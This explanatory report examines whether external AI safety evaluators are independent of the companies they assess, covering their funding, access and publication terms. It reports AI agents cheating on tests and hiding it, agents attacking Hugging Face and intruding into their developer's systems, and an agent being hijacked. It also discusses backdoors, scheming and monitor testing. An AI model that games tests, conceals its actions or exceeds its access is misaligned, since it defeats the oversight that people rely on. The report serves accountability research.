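These counts do not include the influence of job prospects. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry, citing Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's 2023 study of industry influence. At that rate, a professor with ten doctoral students can expect seven to take jobs at companies. She may hesitate to criticize a developer that is about to interview some of them, even if it has never paid her. She may also need her former students' help to get access to a model.

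### Undisclosed ties

The most thorough recent study of undisclosed ties concerns social media research, which depends on some of the same companies as AI safety research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for each of the 1,210 authors' ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or collaboration. They counted only ties within the three to five years covered by the journals' disclosure rules.

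About half the papers (49%) had such a tie, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere. In 227 papers, the authors declared no competing interests, yet 42% of those papers had a tie. Of 80 academic editors, 34% also had a tie to industry, as did about 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals printed. If anonymous reviewers have ties at a similar rate, at most one paper in five had no ties among its authors, editors and reviewers.

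Collaboration was the most common tie, and having written a paper with a Google employee three years ago is a much weaker tie than being paid by Google. However, when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records missed most company funding, showing only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Only 21% of authors had ties to the industry, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. But authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties, so someone looking for a leading expert on social media would probably find one who had them.

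The same percentages may not apply to AI safety, but the study shows that a declaration of no competing interests can be poor evidence that an academic is independent, even in journals that require authors to disclose their ties.

### Is AI funding like tobacco funding?

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which began funding health research in the 1950s after scientists linked smoking to lung cancer. By 1986 the industry's research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on work that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Lawyers often chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was good, but most of it was unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list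 of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

Companies can influence university research by choosing which topics and researchers to fund. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Suppose that 100 researchers study whether chatbots harm teenagers. Half use a method that finds harm, half use one that doesn't, and each publishes two papers a year. A company then gives 20 researchers in the second group enough money to publish five papers a year each. The share of papers that find no harm rises from 50% to 62%, although no researcher has changed their method or conclusions.

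In heart medicine, companies similarly funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe. Those scientists became prominent and influenced the rest of the field.

The social media study found a pattern consistent with selection. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, a topic that puts more of the responsibility on users, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The data can't show whether money changed the researchers' interests or went to people who already had those interests.

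The comparison between technology and tobacco companies is weaker on motive. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over internal documents that showed what their funding was for. No similar set of documents exists for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that these companies intended to distort research.

Tobacco companies also had little to gain from an honest answer about smoking, because they could not make cigarettes safe. An AI developer, by contrast, often wants to know about a flaw. If an academic finds that strangers can take control of a customer's AI agent, the developer can fix the problem and sell a better product. Its interests are more likely to conflict with the public's over whether it should have released the agent at all, or whether the law should make it pay for the damage. Industry funding is therefore more worrying for research on those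 questions than for research on how to repair a model.

Funding also does not necessarily bias an individual scientist. To show bias, someone would have to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers who studied the same question, as medical researchers have done with drug trials. The counts above do not include such a comparison for AI safety.

Technical choices can favour a company even when each is defensible. A 2025 essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues compares two studies involving Meta. In one, on well-being, Meta's researchers treated a benefit as statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. The other, a collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, found that people who stopped using the platform voted for Donald Trump less often. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least that large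 about 1.5% of the time. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers got a p-value of 0.076 and called the result not significant, though it would have passed the 10% threshold used in the well-being study. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but readers of the two papers would get a more favourable view of Meta than if both had used the same standard.

### What a public model hides

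Many academics have only black-box access to a company's leading model, which means they can enter prompts and read the responses, as customers do. White-box access also lets researchers examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results.

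Black-box testers can show that a failure exists by triggering it, but they can't rule out others because they can't try every possible input. For example, a model might have a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, which a tester is unlikely to guess. With white-box access, a tester can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for failures much more efficiently.

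Casper and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservatives or liberals. She can pose as each through a public interface and compare the replies, but her questions may not reveal the flattery. If she has access to the model's internal state, she can check whether it shows which kind of user she claimed to be. If it doesn't, the model probably can't tailor its answers to her politics, whatever she asks.

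Other problems are hidden from outsiders for simpler reasons. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The model may also have abilities that its developer trained it not to use, and a small amount of further training can bring them back. In public training datasets, researchers have found images of child abuse that earlier checks had missed, but they can't search datasets that companies keep secret.

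The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out black-box audits, disagreed with this criticism in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She argued that auditors should establish whether a system treats people badly and leave the explanation to the engineers who have to repair it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, because it gives direct evidence of how a system behaves.

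O'Neil's argument is convincing for a system that screens job applicants, because its past decisions would show whether it rejected too many women. It is less convincing for a model that might help with a biological weapon once in ten million conversations. Her audits also use all the historical data she can get from companies, sometimes with a regulator's help. A professor with an ordinary account has no such records, so the professor's access is worse than O'Neil's even though both have only black-box access.

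Academics can get around some of these limits by studying models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Researchers used such open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. This approach doesn't reveal flaws that only the closed model has.

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, the outside evaluators known to have tested leading closed models had black-box access and some documentation. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 offer more than that to four chosen assessors, but they offer nothing to a professor who doesn't work with one of the four.

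Academics can also work directly with a company, but then the company usually sets the terms. In the 2020 election study, Meta had to approve all the experimental designs, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". In an earlier programme, Social Science One, researchers waited almost two years for Meta's data. After publishing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified.

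### Account bans and the safe harbour

Researchers may have to break a company's rules to test its model. In 2024, the terms of leading AI companies prohibited much of this testing, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. They barred researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (getting past their safeguards), even to assess threats to national security. Companies could ban or sue anyone who did.

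*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. A ban can also end a researcher's other projects with the same model. Some researchers therefore choose safer topics, such as testing for harmful text instead of harmful images, or tell only a few close colleagues what they have found. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem is.

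A company can put heavy pressure on researchers who rely on its data. X told some social media researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise of legal and technical protection. A company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure policy, which sets out how to test and how to report a flaw. It also would not suspend their accounts for this work.

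The technical part is harder, because a researcher asking for bomb-making instructions looks just like a criminal asking for them. A company could decide for itself who counts as a researcher, but it might favour its friends. Longpre and colleagues say there was already a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff helped people get into its access programmes. They suggest that companies let universities or non-profits approve researchers instead. For example, a university could vet a student's plan to test a chatbot for weapons advice, and the developer would then leave her account open. Alternatively, companies could explain each suspension and let the researcher appeal, which would also protect people who don't work at a university.

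Developers have been slow to adopt these ideas. In July 2023 several promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. Almost a year after the White House promise, few of the developers had kept it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

US prosecutors have a policy of not charging people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue or ban them, however, and testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not count as security research. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with people who test their security, published a standard set of legal protections for AI researchers that also covers safety research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry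 framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that the framework is voluntary. Developers that don't adopt it can still ban researchers.

A safe harbour would make academics more willing to run risky tests and publish the results, but it would not give them access to the model's internals. They would also still need to know whom to tell about the flaws they find. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at a 2024 workshop, described by Freedom to Tinker, that this was unclear when a flaw in one company's model also affected every company that had built products on it.

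### Novelty, philanthropy and slow publication

Academics without ties to industry still need publications and citations, and surprising results are easier to publish than dull ones. A researcher who tries 100 attacks on a new model and sees them all fail has learned something useful, but she may struggle to publish it. If one attack works, she can publish a paper and may get press coverage. The public therefore hears more about models' failures than about successful defences, and can't tell whether an academic who has published nothing about a model found no flaw or never looked. The same incentive makes false alarms more likely and discourages researchers from repeating old tests on each new model, even though that would help users.

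Charitable money can influence research too. A foundation has no model to sell, but if its staff believe that AI may cause human extinction, they may prefer applicants who agree. That would shift a field in the same way as selection by companies. Personal networks also influence research. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* thought AI safety researchers were probably prejudiced against traditional academia because they believed much of the good work came from elsewhere. A funder who shares that view may overlook a good university team.

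Academic publishing is also slow compared with AI development. Casper and colleagues released their paper in January 2024 and presented it at a conference that June. Test results that took as long to publish could easily describe a model its developer had already replaced. Gnewuch and Ruas's figures on company funding, published in December 2025, stop in 2022 because their database had no later records for some conferences.

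Many academics avoid the delay of peer review by posting a preprint, a version that reviewers have not yet approved. Bak-Coleman and colleagues released their 2026 study of undisclosed ties this way. A preprint about a dangerous flaw can reach people while they are still using the model, but they must decide whether to believe it before other specialists have checked it.

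## Who are the external evaluators, and who pays them?

A developer may want its new model tested within a few weeks, by people who have tested many others. Few professors can drop their other work to do that, so specialist organisations have taken it on. Charitable donors, customers or governments pay them, and many of these funders have their own interests in AI.

### METR and its donors

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is the best known of the charities. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, and it grew out of another non-profit's evaluation work, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that it had about 30 people in a shared office building in Berkeley in April 2026. Its staff measure what AI agents can do without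 human help, investigate accidents and review developers' own reports on risk.

METR has never accepted money from AI companies. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run by the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people who work at the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but Barnes wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding.

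METR announced in its *Updates* on 14 August 2026 that donors had committed around $71 million in six months. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database of charities, lists METR's 2025 revenue as $13.6 million and its operating budget as $8.2 million. Donors often pay large commitments over several years, so METR's annual income may not have grown as much as the comparison suggests. Even so, the commitments were nearly five times the roughly $15 million that METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said its three main lines of work could use well in 2026, at about $5 million each.

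METR now seems to lack people more than money. Barnes has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, and AI companies compete for the same ones with very high pay. Six METR researchers, equal to a fifth of its staff in April, are now working inside Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has also agreed to assess OpenAI.

METR does receive large numbers of free tokens from AI companies. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the companies normally charge by the token. The gift is valuable because an agent that works for hours on a hard task can use a great many. METR's recent fundraising should make it easier to buy tokens if the companies stopped donating them, but METR could not buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refused.

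Other charities may find it harder to raise money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is one of the four assessors OpenAI chose in November 2026. It will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after the later stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

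### Evaluators with customers

Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, for example, tests models on professional work such as law and finance. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, makes tools for examining the calculations inside a model. Its researchers will watch OpenAI's training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour. They will publish some findings but report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

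Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence that Goodfire's founders care about more than a quick sale. But a company that might still sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a consultant can do that without being independent, so the public should not treat its work as an audit.

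Apollo Research, a third assessor, started as a charity and is now mainly a business. It specialises in assessing models for scheming, where a model secretly works against the people in charge. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early charitable grant. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that can make profits for its shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its work to exceed what a non-profit could supply. The investment firm 50Y led its first round of investment, and donors still pay for part of its research and its work on governance.

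Apollo Research also asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from a company Apollo evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in that company must stay out of the evaluation.

These rules deal with bribes and shareholdings, but they don't remove the wish to be hired again. The tools Apollo is building to monitor AI agents that write code create a different problem. Apollo wants companies at the frontier of agent development as early customers. At OpenAI, it will assess whether existing safeguards would catch a model that tried to subvert them. Finding the safeguards weak would help the market for Apollo's tools, but Apollo may prefer not to embarrass OpenAI if it hopes to sell the tools there. A reader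 can't tell which incentive is stronger, or whether either affects the work.

Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before profit. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who publicly criticised OpenAI after leaving. He would be hard to silence, but the other two directors can outvote him.

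### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work and try to make Anthropic's models misbehave. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly because it considered the work urgent, but it said in the same announcement that the money should in the long term come from "pooled or government sources".

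Accenture was already doing a lot of business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other companies use its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture also had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found that Claude sometimes hides its mistakes from users, Accenture's consultants would have to explain the finding to clients they had advised to install Claude.

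The fee may matter less than this other business. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Having so many other clients may not make Accenture as hard to sway as DeAngelo would expect. She was writing about clients who buy audits and need their auditor to be credible, whereas most of Accenture's clients buy advice and software projects and might not leave over a lenient report on Claude.

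More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. They wanted evaluators inside AI companies to meet minimum conditions: no frontier developer should own or govern them, they should have no other significant business with one, and no payment should depend on what they find. Accenture is a separate company, and nothing public suggests that its fee depends on its findings. But a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff would almost certainly count as significant business.

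Accenture is more likely to meet Anthropic's own standard for independence. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published four weeks later, calls for evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it.

There is still a case for the arrangement, because nobody had yet set up a pooled or government fund and waiting for one would have delayed the work. Accenture can also supply far more people than METR. Anthropic has since brought in METR, which covers its own costs, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. If METR and Accenture examined the same safeguards and published separately, readers could compare their findings, and a commercial reason for Accenture to be lenient with Anthropic would not affect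 METR. If they divided the subjects between them, readers would have only Accenture's findings on its share.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Accenture's ties to Anthropic were public from the start, but Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, damaged its reputation in 2024 by not disclosing a payment from OpenAI. The payment was for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI models, which Epoch had commissioned from mathematicians and launched that November. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper only after that announcement.

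OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch apologised in January 2025. It said that its contract had stopped it from disclosing the funding sooner, and that OpenAI had promised orally not to train models on the problems. Epoch was also preparing a set of problems that OpenAI could not see.

No one has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch later tested it, but OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power, which could explain the gap. Still, readers had to take the 25% on trust from two organisations that had kept quiet about their relationship. If Epoch had announced the payment and OpenAI's access in November, readers could have taken them into account when they saw the score.

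Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements on access to data. Its *Our funding* page lists OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath, and again in 2026 for an audit of its data. It also lists Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic for other projects. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. Disclosure and editorial independence would prevent a repeat of 2024, but Epoch still has developers as customers and could lose them.

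The same list shows that Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch about $47.8 million since June 2022. That is about 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that these will pay off in the situations where its work matters most, but its savings also grow when investors become more excited about AI.

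### Donors with shares in developers

Coefficient Giving's largest backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes estimates that the couple donated a stake of up to 0.8% in Anthropic to a non-profit. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, the stake could be worth more than $7 billion. Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer, alleged that it helps fund METR and that METR therefore has a conflict of interest when it reviews Anthropic.

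Protos did not verify the allegation. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's public list of donors names neither Coefficient Giving nor the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, but it gives no amounts and ends with "many others". METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the matters it sorts into six levels of secrecy, so an outsider can't be sure which donors the list leaves out.

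METR has a more visible link to an Anthropic investor. It has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main backer, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic pays METR for favourable reviews, but it doesn't address Sacks's criticism because it doesn't cover money from investors or personal friendships.

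Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broadest version of the criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He led the study of undisclosed ties in social media research, and has mapped the links among AI companies, charitable funders and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants evaluators inside AI companies to be independent. He found that some people had ties to several of these organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the money reached their inspectors through a charity.

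He doesn't claim that any of these people distorted a finding, and the map can't show whether they did. A donor's shares could affect a report only if the evaluator expected the donor to dislike its findings and give less as a result. METR would be at less risk than Epoch because, according to Impala's entry, no single source provides half of METR's revenue. Many of these donors give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. A reassuring report might disappoint such a donor more than an alarming one, even if the donor had a fortune in Anthropic shares. So the money could push an evaluator towards either reassuring or alarming findings.

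But Bak-Coleman is mostly writing about independence in appearance, and his argument there is strong. He quotes METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which METR should imagine publishing the full details of any conflict among the staff on an assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the result. British accountants use a similar test. METR's test should pick up a researcher whose husband works at Anthropic. However, the passage covers staff and not what METR's donors own. METR also has to judge for itself what a reasonable outsider would think.

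METR also promises to disclose any conflicts that it can't remove. In one report, it wrote that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees were based in its shared office building. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but argues that stricter rules would disqualify many of its people. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client, for instance, would normally have to stay away from that client's audit. Disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but they still can't tell whether a friendship softened what METR wrote, or by how much.

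Applying the accountants' rule strictly would exclude most people who know how to test a frontier model, because they have worked at a developer, studied with people who do, or live in the same few neighbourhoods around San Francisco. An evaluator without them would look more independent but find fewer flaws. It would be more practical to bar a researcher only from evaluating the company where her friends work, though with so few developers, that might leave her few models to test.

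Developers can also influence staffing. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of its assessors' teams. A company has good reason to check the background of anyone who will see its secrets, but this power would also let it reject a researcher for criticizing its last model.

### Government institutes

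Taxpayers pay the staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The staff don't need to please a client or a foundation, but they do need developers to give them access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary.

A joint project between OpenAI and CAISI shows how useful that access can be. In July 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and CAISI's experts learned how it was built. They later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released version. At first, they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker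 control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

A developer that disliked such findings could decline to take part next time. Officials at an institute set up to test frontier models have a reason to be tactful, because they would find it hard to explain to their minister why it could no longer test them. METR also depends on developers for access, but it can turn to other research without a politician's approval.

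Governments also decide what their institutes look for. Both bodies began as AI safety institutes. In February 2025, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI and told it to test models for threats to national security and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

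After these changes, a tester at either institute can report a security flaw as honestly as before, but she probably won't test for anything that a minister has removed from the list.

Political decisions can also affect the charities' funding. The UK institute is one of METR's supporters, so METR might have less money if the British government cut the institute's budget.

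## What may external evaluators see and publish?

External evaluators have mostly tested AI models from outside the company, sending prompts through an application programming interface (API) and collecting the replies. Until recently, companies called them in only after training, shortly before the public launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of external testing as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence to them.

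During 2026, some external evaluators began working inside the companies. They can see far more there, but their freedom to publish what they see has grown more slowly than their access.

### Testing from outside

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on terms that were generous for an external evaluator. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, answered a questionnaire and described some internal incidents. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

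METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's staff would check for confidential material and leave conclusions about safety alone. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. An informal understanding is also easiest to honour when the findings are mild, as METR's were. It did not think the model had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement.

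The same post gives one reason outside testing may become less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but clumsily enough for people to notice. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch something worse. If the next model misbehaves less, it may be more honest or just better at avoiding detection. METR said that nobody could tell which from ordinary pre-release testing, because telling the difference would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

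If a model lets people switch it off during a test, its developer may have trained it to do well on that kind of test. John Steidley of the research group Palisade Research has argued that outsiders need the training data to find out whether this happened.

METR had already begun to get some of this access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR wrote each developer a private report, and non-public facts could appear in the public report only if the developers approved them. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents.

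### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

On 29 July the external evaluators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both fell outside those dates.

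The agreement also excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned repairs would help. METR had wanted independent investigators to examine the causes and the repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months, and thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

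OpenAI first planned two days on site. The investigators' draft raised questions about how the company had assembled its data, so OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That kind of search can miss agents that encouraged the attack without breaking into anything. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some repeats, which it had selected with a simple search for use of the agents' main message board.

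To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Evaluators can make this kind of check whenever a company gives them two sets of records that should match. It works less well if the company has removed the same things from both, although the investigators saw no sign of that.

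The external evaluators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model behind the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. They could ask for more data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues caught a number of mistakes in it and expect that others remain. Sol often accepted the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. About 5% of the attacking agents had also been running Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part in the attack to summarise the evidence about it. The investigators did not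 notice Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of Sol, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could describe the general terms of the arrangement and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

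Wijk and colleagues also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, whereas in June METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change its tone. In a footnote, they write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Nothing public contradicts their conclusions, which they stand by. Still, the footnote shows that an evaluator who takes no money from a developer can have another reason to treat that developer leniently.

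A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and thought the law should require it if companies would not offer it. In OpenAI's favour, it had no obligation to invite anyone, and it twice gave the investigators more time and data than it had first planned. But crash investigators don't need an airline's invitation, and the airline doesn't choose which weeks they examine.

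### The September pledges

On 12 September, while METR was examining Anthropic's research data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees. According to Mowshowitz, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman's phrase was "employee-like access", which could mean many things because employees' access varies by role.

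The researchers' public letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out what such access should involve. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company and have full editorial control. They should disclose their conflicts of interest and reduce them.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
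3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board and to publish their findings and evidence. The company may have a limited time to redact material, but only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on keeping.
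5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including systems, data, tools, offices and one-to-one conversations with staff. Companies may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

The fourth condition may be the hardest to enforce, because a developer that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator the next year and say that its needs have changed.

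The chief executives of Transluce and Vals AI signed the letter, as did a member of METR's policy staff. Their organisations could gain from a rule requiring every frontier developer to embed evaluators. Readers therefore have some reason to discount the signatories' enthusiasm for embedding, but less reason to discount the first condition, which would restrict the business these organisations can do.

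The letter recommends turning such conditions into standards and gives the example of AEF-1, the forum's own standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to describe its working conditions in its report on OpenAI, which should make them easier to compare with another evaluator's.

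Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they can support. The first requires an audit of a particular system over a limited period. The second and third require progressively deeper examination and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of the fourth level because OpenAI chose the dates and supplied all the records.

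### What OpenAI agreed to in November

Anthropic has since admitted Accenture, METR and SecureBio, and METR's researchers reportedly have the employee-level access that Anthropic promised.

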